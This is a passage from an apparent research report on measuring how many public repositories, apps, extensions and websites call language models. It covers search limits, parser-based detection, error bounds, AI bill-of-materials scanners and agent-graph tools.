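A dependency shows only that a model library is available to a program. Confirming that the program uses the library means finding the call in the code, mostly with a parser when there are thousands of projects. In September 2026, Zine and colleagues confirmed 5,398 of 10,283 candidate Python repositories in this way. They searched for candidates, filtered them by popularity and activity, parsed the code, compared it with a list of known functions and checked samples by hand. Mistakes in the search matter most, because the parser can remove irrelevant projects but can't recover ones the search missed.

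### Finding candidates

Some of the search terms were names, such as "vllm", and others were fragments of code, such as `from openai import OpenAI`. Both kinds of term find only code that GitHub's search covers, and GitHub states that "Exhaustive search is not supported". GitHub says the search leaves out files over 350 KiB, generated code and code copied in from other projects. It also covers only the default branch of each repository and may skip very large repositories.

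GitHub also limits how many matches a search returns. The website shows at most 100 results, while a program can retrieve up to 1,000 per search, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*. A popular library has far more than 1,000 matches.

Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, worked around the limit by dividing their searches by file size. They were looking for every Python project that uses one of five frameworks for running models on one's own hardware. For each framework, they ran about 1,000 queries, each covering a 500-byte range of file sizes and returning fewer than 1,000 files. They stopped at 500 KB because a preliminary search had found no relevant files above that size. But GitHub's *Searching code* gives 384 KB as the maximum searchable file size, so larger relevant files could exist without appearing in the results. The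 loss is probably small, since few people write Python files that long.

Limits on downloading can exclude more files. For *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts from public code, researchers estimated that about 153,000 files matched their search but could download only 93,142. They concluded that their data represented about 61% of open-source use of language models through APIs. That is true only if the 153,000 files included every relevant one, which GitHub's search does not guarantee.

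Zine and colleagues then kept only repositories with at least 50 stars and some activity since the start of 2025. They removed forks (copies of other repositories), archived projects and any repository with a word such as "tutorial", "demo" or "example" in its name. The name rule is blunt, since it would remove a working product called `demo-booker`, which schedules sales demonstrations, and keep a student's coursework with a neutral name.

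### Parsing the code and matching calls

A text search can't tell a working call from one that a developer has commented out. A parser can, because it turns each file into an abstract syntax tree, a nested structure that records what each piece of code is. For the line of the email program that calls the model, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
Assignment
    name:  response
    value: Call
        function:     client.responses.create
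        model:        "gpt-6-astra"
        instructions: TASK
        input:        email_text
```

The syntax tree omits comments, and a help message that mentions `client.responses.create` appears in it as a string rather than a call. Tracing names can also show that `client` came from `OpenAI()` and that `OpenAI` came from the `openai` library.

Zine and colleagues compared each tree with a list of interfaces, the functions and classes through which a program runs or configures a model. They took the list from each library's documentation. For OpenAI's SDK, it contains the three functions that generate text. For Hugging Face Transformers, it contains several classes that load models, but also `AutoTokenizer`, which only splits text into tokens. They counted a repository as confirmed if it had a single match, so the 5,398 could include projects that use Transformers just to count tokens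 or to train a model and don't contain a model call. The OpenAI figure is closer to a count of projects that call a model.

| Library | Repositories | Share of the 5,398 | Correct out of 60 detections checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SDK | 3,864 | 72% | 59 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 3,000 | 56% | 55 |
| vLLM | 1,022 | 19% | 60 |

The three counts add up to 7,886, which is 46% more than the actual number of repositories, because about a third of the repositories use more than one library. The published overlaps imply that roughly 2,300 repositories use OpenAI's SDK alone but only about 30 use vLLM alone. Programs that run models with vLLM often load a tokenizer from Transformers, which may explain most of vLLM's overlap with the other libraries.

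Some of these projects are agents, but it's hard to tell how many. Zine and colleagues found explicit settings for a model in 5,118 repositories, and could sort 1,850 of them by the topic tags that developers give their projects on GitHub. Of these, 914 had tags related to agents or tool use, which is 49% of the projects they could sort and 18% of all 5,118. The true share could be above or below 49%, because developers choose their own tags and most of these projects have none.

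A confirmed call may also be old. Among the model names the parser could read in OpenAI calls, the most common were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all more than two years old by the time of the search. The parser couldn't determine a value for about a quarter of the settings in OpenAI calls, often because the program gets it from the machine's settings or the user.

### How many of the detections were right

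The last column of the table comes from a manual check of 180 detections, 60 for each library. Of these, 174 were correct, a precision of 96.7%. Zine and colleagues chose 60 per library because a reviewer who checks that many has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if the true error rate is 5%.

Precision is probably higher for repositories than for individual detections, because a repository with several detections is correctly listed if any one of them is right. The six errors were also fairly minor for counting model calls, since the parser identified the wrong library but the program may still have been calling a model. Five were calls to a `generate` function from a library other than Transformers, and the sixth was a call in OpenAI's format made through a library other than OpenAI's.

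The paper also reports that the parser found 98.9% of the settings, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a reply, in the calls it had detected. This recall figure doesn't measure how many calls the parser found.

### About eight chat calls per repository

The study doesn't count call sites, but its data allow a rough estimate. A program that uses OpenAI's chat interface passes the conversation in an option called `messages`, which the parser found 32,022 times. That is a mean of 8.4 per repository across the 3,829 with explicit OpenAI settings, or 8.3 across all 3,864. So a repository that uses OpenAI's SDK sets up a chat call in about eight places on average.

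The estimate is too low in some respects. It would miss the email program, which uses OpenAI's newer interface, with `instructions` and `input` instead of `messages`. A helper function shared by many parts of a program counts once, however many prompts pass through it. The estimate could be too high in other respects, because the parser keeps every alternative when a program chooses between values for an option. Zine and colleagues caution against treating each occurrence as a separate choice by the project.

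The mean may also be far from typical. If call sites are distributed as unevenly as in the 40 agents that Weng and colleagues read, a few large projects account for much of the total and most repositories have fewer than eight. Projects with under 50 stars are probably smaller, and applying the mean to them would be a guess. Still, the mean suggests that there are several times as many places in code that call a model as there are repositories.

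### What zero misses in 90 can rule out

To look for missed projects, Zine and colleagues read 90 of the candidates that the parser had rejected, 30 for each library. None used an interface that the parser should have found, but a sample of 90 can easily miss a rare problem.

If a fraction *p* of the parser's 10,283 − 5,398 = 4,885 rejections were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 90 would contain no mistakes is (1 − *p*)^90. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.3%, so a higher error rate would have been unlikely to produce a clean sample. At the 95% confidence level, then, the parser may have missed up to 3.3% of the 4,885, or roughly 160 projects, which would raise the total from 5,398 to around 5,560.

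The calculation is approximate because it pools three samples. A sample of 30 with no misses is compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, so the evidence for any one library is much weaker than for the three combined. Pooling works well if each library's search produced about a third of the rejected candidates. If nearly all of them came from one search, the relevant sample size would be closer to 30 than to 90, and the limit would be closer to 460 projects.

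The check also looked only for the three libraries, so it correctly rejected projects that used none of them, even if they called a model through Anthropic's SDK or with hand-written request code. The 90 candidates all came from the search results, so they provide no information about repositories that the search never returned. There could be a few hundred of those or many thousands, and reading more of the rejected candidates would not narrow the range.

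Miss rates can be much higher when the target is harder to find. *PromptSet* reviewed 200 files in which its program had found no prompts, and 36 (18%) did contain some. If the same rate held for the roughly 56,000 files without a reported prompt, the program missed prompts in about 10,000 of them. The program had to recover the text of a prompt, which a developer can store almost anywhere, while Zine and colleagues only needed to find one recognisable function in a repository.

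Many misses arise because the evidence is spread over several files. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for poor practices in code that calls models, such as setting no limit on the length of a reply. The tool reads one file at a time. On 381 files labelled by hand, it made 86 errors (31 false alarms and 55 misses). The researchers traced 60 of the errors to values that the tool could not follow through variables, wrappers or other files. Another 14 involved configuration elsewhere in the project or settings that take effect only at run time, and 12 depended on which path the program takes when it runs.

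These are errors in detecting poor practices, so the tool's precision and recall can't be used as estimates for a search for model calls. But wrappers cause a similar problem for both tasks. If the shop's developer moves `ask` into its own file, a parser that reads one file at a time will find a model call in that file and none in the file that handles emails. The repository still counts as calling a model, but a count of the files involved would be too low. If the developer moves `ask` into a separate package, as in the earlier example, the email program's repository would drop out of the count.

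### Other samples, other totals

The choice of filters can change a count much more than the parser's errors do. Majidi and colleagues report how many repositories used each framework before and after filtering. They removed projects with fewer than ten stars and ten forks, no activity in the past year, only one contributor, or fewer than 100 commits.

| Framework | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
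|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 7,057 | 1,821 | 26% |
| LMDeploy | 463 | 45 | 10% |
| FlashInfer | 371 | 52 | 14% |
| SGLang | 315 | 54 | 17% |
| TensorRT-LLM | 70 | 15 | 21% |

Even the order changes, with LMDeploy falling from second to fourth. Zine and colleagues, with their 50-star minimum, found 1,022 repositories that use vLLM. The two studies therefore give three counts of public Python projects that use vLLM, and the largest is about seven times the smallest. Some of the difference between the studies may come from their dates and detection rules. The drop from 7,057 to 1,821 comes entirely from the filters, because both counts start from the same search.

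The single-contributor rule would exclude the shop's email program, because one developer wrote it. The rule makes sense for Majidi and colleagues, who wanted mature software, but in a census it would remove many of the small tools that are easiest to overlook.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* used much looser rules and found 28,065 repositories. The researchers searched Sourcegraph, which covers public GitHub repositories with at least five stars, for 363 code patterns from 23 Hugging Face libraries. They set no limit on age and parsed the matching files to confirm that each project made a call. The total is more than nine times the 3,000 Transformers users that Zine and colleagues found, although the search took place 19 months earlier, in February 2025. The number of libraries explains part of the difference. Two of the five most common libraries are `diffusers`, for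 generating images, and `timm`, for recognising them, so many of the 28,065 projects may not use a language model.

To identify which models the projects load, the researchers also had to follow data through the code. If a program contains `from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`, the call includes the model's name. If it contains `from_pretrained(MODEL)`, the analysis has to trace `MODEL` back to a fixed value. They linked 12,180 repositories, or 43%, to a model listed on Hugging Face. This method can fail to identify the model when a program reads its name from a settings file, even if the program runs the model every day.

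All 50 of the links checked by hand were correct. By the same reasoning as for the 90 rejected repositories, this is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The check measures only precision, so it doesn't establish how many of the other 15,885 repositories load a language model.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues analysed a sample of 692 systems, so this number isn't a count of how many systems call a model. They aimed to collect 500 repositories through a keyword search, starting with the most recently updated, and added 100 from an earlier study. Removing eight duplicates should have left 592, and they don't explain the difference. They checked each project's README and manifest to confirm that it was likely to use a model. Their tool later reported at least one poor practice in 509 of the 692 systems, and most of those must contain a call for the tool to flag. The other 183 may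 have well-written calls, calls that the tool can't detect, or no calls.

| Study | Language | Minimum stars | Age or activity | Demos and small projects | Projects that the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zine and colleagues | Python | 50 | Active since January 2025 | Removed if the name suggests a demo or tutorial | Popular, maintained projects that use one of three libraries |
| Majidi and colleagues | Python | 10, or 10 forks | Active in the past year | Removed if there is one contributor or under 100 commits | Team projects that run their own models |
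| *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* | Python | 5 | Any age | No stated rule | Projects that use Hugging Face libraries, including abandoned ones |
| Chenail-Larcher and colleagues | Python files only | 3 | Updated in the past year | No stated rule | Very recently updated projects that mention a model, plus 100 established ones |

All four studies cover only Python. Their totals can't be added together, because the same popular project could appear in all four.

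### What a minimum number of stars leaves out

*The Fault in Our Stars* (Maj, Muroya and colleagues, 2024) advises against filtering repositories by stars, which it says measure "some unclear notion of popularity". It argues that researchers should first define the population they want to describe and then sample from it. Researchers do have good reasons to filter by stars, because a study of how developers configure models in working software is better without coursework and abandoned experiments.

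A minimum star count can exclude most repositories. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026) reports star counts for 116,211 GitHub repositories where coding agents had opened pull requests. Of these, 80.7% had no stars, 13.7% had between one and nine, and only 2.4% had more than 100. A 50-star minimum would have kept between 2.4% and 5.6% of the repositories.

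Díaz and colleagues measured how many of these projects contain files that help a team direct its coding agents, such as written instructions or specifications. They examined all 2,807 repositories in the most popular group and a random 1,000 from each of three less popular groups, except for some that they could no longer copy. They then weighted each group by its true size. In the most popular group, 65.3% of projects had at least one such file, but the weighted figure for the whole population was 21.7%. Extrapolating from the most popular group alone would have overestimated the share by a factor of about three.

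Model calls might not follow the same pattern. Popular projects tend to be larger, which gives them more places to use a model. But people also create many small repositories to try out a model, and those might contain calls more often than established software does. So the share of projects that call a model could be higher or lower among repositories with 50 stars than among all repositories.

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents in 128,018 projects, acknowledges that even a ten-star minimum "excludes the vast majority of repositories". GitHub, which looked at public repositories in general, counted 1.13 million with a model SDK, about 200 times the 5,398 that Zine and colleagues confirmed. Both figures could be accurate, since they describe different populations and GitHub did not require a confirmed call.

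Unpopular projects are harder to survey because they disappear faster. Díaz and colleagues selected repositories that had been active by July 2025 and tried to copy them in August 2026. They could not copy 2.7% of the most popular group and 14.4% of those with no stars, mostly because the owners had deleted the repositories or made them private. A survey of unpopular projects therefore goes out of date quickly, and nobody can repeat it exactly.

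A random sample would avoid the dependence on search terms. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026) started from an index of all GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, selected the 116,013 that were not forks and had at least 100 stars, 100 commits and a commit in 2026, and drew 10,000 of them at random. The same design would work for counting repositories that call a model, although the paper did not look for model calls. If a parser found a call in 600 of the 10,000, the estimate for all 116,013 would be about 7,000 repositories, give or take 500 for sampling error.

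With this design, a helpdesk program whose description never mentions a language model is as likely to be selected as a project called `awesome-llm-agent`. The parser could still miss the program's call, and the estimate would apply only to projects with at least 100 stars. The method is also slow, because in this example the parser would have to read 9,400 projects in which it finds no call.

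## Model calls that inventories do not record

A program can call a model without declaring a model library, and a call missing from one record may well appear in another. The term "unrecorded call" is therefore useful only when it specifies which record lacks the call. In the version of the email program that writes its own web request, the manifest doesn't mention a model. A scanner that recognises the address `api.openai.com` could still add the call to an AI bill of materials, and OpenAI would have a log of the request. If the shop keeps a register (a list of its AI systems for oversight), the call could be missing from that too, because nobody thought of a helpdesk program as AI.

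Records of the same software can differ even in which ordinary libraries they list. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined the software bills of materials that GitHub generates for repositories. The researchers took 9,575 Python entries without a version number and looked for each library in the project's `requirements.txt`, the most widely used manifest file in Python. They found 5,961 there, so a search of that file alone would have missed the other 3,614 (38%). Some of those were probably in a different manifest file, and others were probably transitive dependencies. The 38% applies only to entries without a version number, so it isn't an error rate for manifests in general.

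A privacy policy is another kind of record, and it is public. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu et al., 2026) compared 25 popular Android apps for mental health and coaching with their privacy policies. In 14 of the policies, the company discloses that an outside AI provider processes users' data, but only five name the provider. Three of the other 11 apps have an AI chatbot as their main feature, though their companies may run their own models and so have no outside provider to disclose.

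### How a call goes missing

| How the program reaches the model | Records that can miss the call or get it wrong | Record that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Web request written by hand | Manifest | Source scan that recognises providers' addresses |
| Through another library | Manifest, scan of the project's own code | Complete lock file, scan of the installed packages |
| Library code copied into the project | Manifest | Source scan that includes the copied code |
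| SDK pointed at another provider | AI bill of materials, which may name the wrong provider | Log of the provider that answers |
| Model chosen at run time | AI bill of materials, which may not name the model | Settings on the running system |
| Low-code workflow | Manifest, scan of ordinary source code | Scan of the workflow files |
| Model on the user's own machine | Provider's logs and bills | Scan for model files or local addresses |

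Handwritten requests are common in open-source Android apps that call a language model. Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025), in *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, read the code of 149 such apps. Of the 132 that rely on a provider's API, 87 send the web requests directly and 45 use a library, which comes from the model provider in only 21 cases. Searching manifests for every known model library would therefore find at most 34% of the 132 apps. Searching only for providers' official SDKs, which is what GitHub means by "LLM SDK", would find at most 16%.

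The 149 projects are mostly small, with a median of eight stars, and 101 have a single contributor. More than half are chatbots. The share of handwritten requests could be much lower in Python, where installing OpenAI's SDK takes one command. Another six apps embed a chat website such as ChatGPT, so their traffic may look to the provider like an ordinary visitor's.

Hau and colleagues also found that a project's public description is an unreliable guide to whether it uses a model. They first searched repository names, descriptions and discussions for 33 terms such as "openai" and "LLM". They then searched the code of repositories tagged "android" and found 46 apps that use a model, 17 of which the first search had missed.

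Inventories can also miss transitive dependencies. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) found that `requirements.txt` files typically list only direct dependencies, so tools that parse only these files miss the rest when there is no lock file. Scanning a project's own code doesn't help much. If the shop used the ready-made helpdesk library from the earlier example, its code would contain only a call such as `helpdesk.summarise`, so the scan has to cover the installed packages to find the model call. The scan also has to cover copied code, and SafeDep's scanner has a separate option for directories of copied or third-party code.

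Sometimes a record includes the call but names the wrong provider. The Chinese model companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both tell developers to reach their models through OpenAI's SDK, and SafeDep says its scanner reports such programs as using OpenAI. A search for DeepSeek in the resulting bills of materials would find nothing, and OpenAI would have no log of the calls. Providers' records can also identify the wrong caller. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents 513 public projects that pass on free access to models, making it harder to tell which programs are using them.

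Settings that take effect only at run time can hide the model's name. Rosebud, a journaling app in the study of mental health apps, downloads its list of models whenever it needs them, so the list isn't in the code that users install. Georgiou and colleagues captured this list and found that it included Gemma, a Google model, although Rosebud's privacy policy names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. Gemma's weights are public, so one of the named companies could be running it, and the finding doesn't prove that Google receives anyone's journal.

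Low-code tools let people build a program by connecting ready-made steps on a screen. In n8n, one such tool, a support team could build the email program from a step that receives mail, a step that calls a model and a step that sends an alert. The program might have no repository or manifest. Trusera's *AI-BOM*, a free scanner from a company that sells software for monitoring agents, can read n8n's workflow files or query a running copy of n8n. But someone has to tell the scanner where to find the files or the running copy, and the support team may not have told anyone about them.

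When a model runs locally, no provider has a log of the calls. Futo Keyboard, one of the Android apps that Hau and colleagues studied, runs a small version of Meta's Llama on the phone. AIROM (2026), an open-source scanner, can recognise model files from their opening bytes, including inside container images, but a model file doesn't prove that any program uses the model. Projects that call models through Ollama don't contain the model files, because Ollama stores them elsewhere. For those projects, the local address in the code is better evidence. Trusera's scanner searches for this address, among others.

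### How AI bill-of-materials scanners work

The name "AI bill of materials" covers two different kinds of document. One describes a model, including its training data, licence and test results. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, tried to write such documents at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. They found that many entries relied on claims by the model's publisher that nobody could verify, and that filling them in by hand was unsustainable at scale. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that automates the work by combining records from a model's development with text generated by a language model.

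The other kind of document lists where a piece of software uses AI, and this kind could help with counting. Practice varies a lot. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting on government software supply chains where participants called for a standard because "everybody is doing it differently".

SafeDep's scanner first parses the source code, maps which functions call which, and compares the calls with signatures, which are patterns that identify known AI libraries or handwritten requests to providers' addresses. A second pass lists the project's declared packages and adds the matches from the first pass, each with a file and line number. SafeDep's example of an entry is the line that creates an Anthropic client. The equivalent in the email program is `client = OpenAI()`, which runs once when the program starts and doesn't send anything to a model. A count of such entries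 would be closer to the number of clients than to the number of call sites.

Cisco's *AI BOM* handles only Python. It works out the full name of each function or class that the code uses and looks for it in a catalogue of AI frameworks. The catalogue can't contain a company's private wrappers, so developers have to register those in a settings file or label them with comments in the code. Developers are most likely to do this if they already know that they are calling a model. The scanner finds the names of the models only in an optional step, in which it calls a language model itself and sends it pieces of code.

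By default, Trusera's scanner searches for text patterns rather than parsing the code. This makes it fast and lets it cover many languages, but it can produce false matches that a parser would avoid. The scanner can also examine running containers, network settings or cloud accounts if the user gives it access. Scanning a cloud account could reveal a model service that no repository mentions.

Most of these scanners can write their results in CycloneDX, which along with SPDX is one of the two main formats for software bills of materials. In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues checked how well both formats covered the information they wanted about a model's security. SPDX 3.0 matched well on a model's identity and test results, while CycloneDX 1.6 had little overlap because it centres on software components. That focus is less of a problem for listing model calls. CycloneDX has a field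 for the places where a component occurs, and AIROM uses it to record the file and line of each occurrence.

A standard format doesn't make the totals comparable. AIROM's documentation includes an example of a small program that answers questions from a set of documents. The scanner lists eight components, including libraries, a prompt and a database, and only one of the eight is a hosted language model. In another example, one component, GPT-4.1, covers 12 places in the code. The number of components can therefore be much higher or much lower than the number of call sites.

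AIROM also correctly gives hosted models no package identifier, because they aren't packages. A company that builds its inventory by importing only entries with package identifiers would therefore leave out calls to these models, even though the bill of materials lists them.

### A scanner that finds 185 components in its own code

Scanners can also list far too many components. When AIROM's developers ran it on its own repository, it found 185 AI components, but 180 of them were test fixtures, which are sample files used to test the scanner. A fixture might contain the line `model="gpt-4-32k"` to check that AIROM detects it, but AIROM never runs that line to call a model. According to AIROM's documentation, the uncorrected results would make AIROM appear to depend on fifty hosted models, although it doesn't call any.

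AIROM deals with this by treating files in folders such as `tests/`, or with names such as `test_*.py`, as test code and hiding components that appear only there from the main results. The rule depends on developers following the usual naming conventions. It might treat fixtures in a folder called `samples/` as production code, and it would leave a working tool in `tests/` out of the main table.

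AIROM's human-readable table omits the fixtures and gives the number omitted, but its CycloneDX file includes them, labeled as excluded. A researcher who collected these files from many projects and counted the entries without checking the label would get 185 for AIROM instead of five. Few projects contain as many fixtures as a scanner does, but careful developers of model-calling software write tests, so the error would tend to be larger for well-tested projects.

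### Four scanners on the same 100 projects

A list of components leaves out how they connect, which matters most for agents. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) presents a scanner that recovers these links. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand its task to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. An ordinary list would contain two agents, two tools and a model, but it wouldn't show which agent can send email or that the research agent can reach the email tool by handing over its task.

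AgentFlow represents a program as a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, stores of memory and controls such as approval rules. Three kinds of link connect them:

- Component links join an agent to its parts, such as its prompt and model.
- Control links show which tool or agent can run next, and whether a control stands in between.
- Data links show where information can travel, for instance when two agents share a memory.

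To build the graph, AgentFlow first looks for 143 constructs from five popular agent frameworks, such as the code that creates an agent or gives it a tool. It then traces each name back to its definition, so that `tools=[send_email]` leads to the actual email tool and its approval rule. Finally it adds the links within each agent and between agents. The bill of materials for a program *P* is a set of pairs taken from the component links:

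BOM(*P*) = {(*a*, *x*) : *a* is an agent, and component links lead from *a* to *x*}

Here *x* can be a prompt, a model, a tool, a memory or another agent. The graph includes every link that the program's structure permits, whether or not the agents use it, because static analysis can't predict what a model will output.

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub by searching for imports of the five frameworks. LangChain and LangGraph, which they treat as one framework, account for 3,823 of the projects, or 71%. The others are CrewAI (947), OpenAI's Agents SDK (442), LlamaIndex (146) and Semantic Kernel (41). The team then drew 20 projects of various sizes for each framework and ran AgentFlow on these 100, alongside the scanners from Trusera, Cisco and Drako.

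| Scanner | Projects analysed | Agents | Models | Prompts | Tools and similar | All entries | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 784 | 260 | 434 | 565 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Drako | 100 | 141 | 201 | 275 | 194 | 971 | 107 |
| Trusera | 100 | 0 | 236 | 0 | 0 | 3,615 | 0 |
| Cisco | 100 | 17 | 90 | 0 | 4 | 141 | 22 |

The number of AI components found in these 100 projects ranges from 141 to 3,615, depending on the scanner. Trusera's scanner produces the longest list, which is mostly packages, models and other general items and includes no agents. The model counts vary less, from 90 to 260, but a model entry is not the same as a call site. In a program built on a framework, the line that sends the request is often inside the framework, where a scan of the project's own code won't find it.

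AgentFlow's count of 784 agents, or eight per analysed project, could be the closest to the truth or could include many mistakes. Two of the researchers checked its bills of materials against the source code, but the paper reports no precision or recall for them. It does report a check of AgentFlow's warnings that text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. Of 100 warnings, 73 were correct, and 9 of 100 agents without a warning had the problem. The misses came mainly from custom wrappers and from tools or workflows that a program sets up in its own way. Cisco's scanner also can't find private wrappers unaided, so some of the same programs would probably be hard for any of the four.

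A scanner that fails to finish can miss a whole project. In another test, an earlier tool called Agentic Radar failed on 29 of 60 projects. If an organisation recorded a failed scan as an empty list, nearly half of these projects would appear to contain no agents.

The figure of 5,399 covers only public Python projects that use one of five frameworks, not all agents. Wang and colleagues exclude finished agent products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, along with low-code agents from services such as Dify and OpenAI's GPT Store. Their search also misses programs whose developers wrote the agent loop without a framework. These exclusions make sense for a tool that analyses framework code, but the excluded products may well run on far more machines than the counted projects.

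### The claim that 60% of AI use is undocumented

Trusera claims in its scanner's PyPI description that "60%+ of AI usage is undocumented." This figure can't be used as an estimate, because Trusera doesn't define "usage" or "undocumented" and gives no source, sample or calculation. No published study appears to supply any of these either. The undocumented share depends on what is counted. If a company's register omits four of its ten programs that call a model, and those four make 90% of the calls, then 40% of the programs but 90% of the calls are undocumented.

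In the Android study, 66% of the apps that rely on a provider's API send handwritten requests. Those calls are missing from manifests but visible in the code, so a good scanner could list them, and the figure does not support the claim.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that depend on pre-trained models, which are models that somebody else has already trained, and found that only 21.2% documented them outside the code. This figure can't be used to estimate how much language model use goes undocumented, because the sample includes models for images and other data, and covers models that developers download rather than hosted services. It does suggest that reading a project's documentation is a poor substitute for reading its code.

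The number of known cases also depends on how researchers detect them. *LLMAID* (2025) describes a detector that uses a language model to recognise AI components in Android apps. On 3,819 apps published between 2019 and 2023, the detector found more than twice as many AI apps as earlier detection had. The count covers AI of every kind, much of it for analysing images, so the factor of two doesn't apply to language model calls. But an estimate of undeclared AI use based on the earlier detection would have missed more than half of the apps that the new detector found.

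To measure the rate properly, researchers would need to draw programs at random, find the model calls in each without relying on any inventory, and check whether a named record contains them. The sample wouldn't have to be large. If 120 out of 200 randomly chosen model-calling programs were missing from their organisations' registers, the estimate would be 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. Persuading enough organisations to open both their private code and their registers would be harder, and those that agreed might keep better records than those that refused.

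## From published code to software that runs

A count of public repositories can overstate how much software is running, because it includes projects that nobody has deployed. It can also understate the amount, possibly by much more, because one codebase may run in millions of copies.

At least half of the 149 open-source Android apps that Hau and colleagues studied have no release on GitHub, so those apps may never have had a finished version for other people to install. But six of the ten most popular, measured by GitHub stars, are available on Google Play.

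Apps that do reach users can stop working while their code stays in circulation. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 26,424 Google Cloud service addresses written into Android AI apps, and TechRadar reports that about two-thirds of them led to infrastructure that no longer existed. The addresses were for cloud services in general, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often model calls fail.

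Counting repositories can also greatly understate the number of deployed agents, as Meta's personal agent, Muse, shows. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. A survey of repositories would include Muse at most once, and not at all if Meta keeps the code private. If each account counts as an agent, there are about nine times as many Muse agents as there were public GitHub repositories with a model SDK in August 2025.

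The number of accounts doesn't determine the number of running instances either. Many of the 10 million people may have tried Muse once and left, and Meta's servers may handle thousands of accounts with one process. An active user might also have several tasks running at once. But the number of accounts does show that a single product can matter more than a very large number of small projects.

### Model calls inside phone apps

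A published app is closer to deployment than a repository, because somebody has at least prepared it for users. Android apps are fairly easy to unpack. The detector in *LLMAID* extracts package names, compiled library names and web addresses from an app, then uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to interpret each one and decide whether it belongs to an AI component. The address `https://api.openai.com/v1/`, for instance, would be a sign that the app calls OpenAI. Its precision and recall were both above 90% in a test on 382 known AI apps. Of the components the detector found in newer apps, 55% were for computer vision.

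A detector of this kind can recognise a provider's address only if the app contains one, and most iPhone apps that call a model may not. Apple encrypts the apps in its store, which makes them hard to unpack, so in *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran apps and recorded what the apps sent. In October 2025 they searched the US App Store for model names and phrases such as "AI writer" and found 5,619 distinct apps. They drew a random sample of 1,092, and six students tried each one on a phone. In 444, the students found a language model feature they could use.

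A tester then routed the phone's traffic through a computer that could decrypt it, typed a known prompt into each app and looked for the request that contained the prompt. In 60 apps, the request carried an API key and went straight to a model provider. In another 355, it went to the developer's server, and the reply contained a model's name or a count of tokens, which suggested that the server had passed the prompt to a model. A search for providers' addresses would have missed these 355 apps, nearly six times as many as it could have found. Gao and colleagues' method can also miss apps, because a server can remove the model's name and the token counts before it replies.

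Most of the open-source Android apps, by contrast, contact a provider's API directly. One likely reason is that a company that pays for its users' model calls wants to keep its key on its own server, whereas an open-source app can ask each user for a key. Gao and colleagues excluded apps that require users to supply a key, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Still, this evidence suggests that most shipped apps don't contact a provider directly, although someone who had read only public code would expect them to.

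The sample also gives a rough range for how many of the 5,619 apps actually use a language model. The students found no such feature in 222 apps and couldn't properly test 426, mostly because of paywalls and registration barriers. The share that uses a model is between 41%, if none of the 426 does, and 80%, if they all do, which is about 2,300 to 4,500 of the 5,619 apps. This assumes that the 222 have no hidden model calls. The range excludes apps that use a model without advertising it, because the search would not have found them.

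Counts based on advertising vary a lot. Cybernews found that 38,630 of 1.8 million apps on Google Play, or 2.1%, marketed AI features, according to Intelligibberish's *Android AI Apps Leaked 730TB of User Data* (2026). *LLMAID* searched the descriptions of 2.3 million apps, used a model to check the matches, and kept 15,517, or 0.7%. Both figures cover AI of every kind. The threefold difference may reflect the dates of the counts and the model's check more than any real change in the apps.

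Searching apps for API keys is no more reliable. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports that the security company Quokka found more than 35,000 Google keys across about 250,000 Android apps. Developers have long used keys in this format for services such as Google Maps, and some of the keys now also give access to Gemini, Google's language model. Another company, Truffle Security, found nearly 3,000 website keys that work with Gemini, although SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying "they were never intended for it". A list of software containing keys that can reach a model would therefore include many programs that use them only for other services, such as maps.

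### Browser extensions and website chatbots

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser, and many of them summarise pages or draft text. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) covers 5,551 extensions that appeared in the Chrome Web Store between 1 January and 15 September 2025 and had AI-related words in their name or description. The store holds up to 180,000 extensions. Dividing 5,551 by 180,000 would understate the share of extensions that mention AI, because the 5,551 leave out extensions released before 2025.

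The researchers were looking for malicious extensions and did not count model calls. Some of the extensions they identified only pose as AI tools and redirect users' web traffic, including two named "Claude search" and "Perplexity search". An extension's name is weak evidence that it calls a model, perhaps weaker than a package's name in a registry, because attackers choose popular names to attract victims.

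The best evidence on how many installed components work comes from websites. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot backed by a commercial language model. Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code. The researchers looked for these markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found them on 10,417 of 38.3 million sites in August 2024 and on 17,474 sites in April 2025.

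In September 2024 they visited 200 of the sites, chosen at random from the first list:

| Condition | Sites that met it |
|---|---|
| Site online | 195 |
| Plugin marker still in the page | 180 |
| Chatbot visible | 162 |
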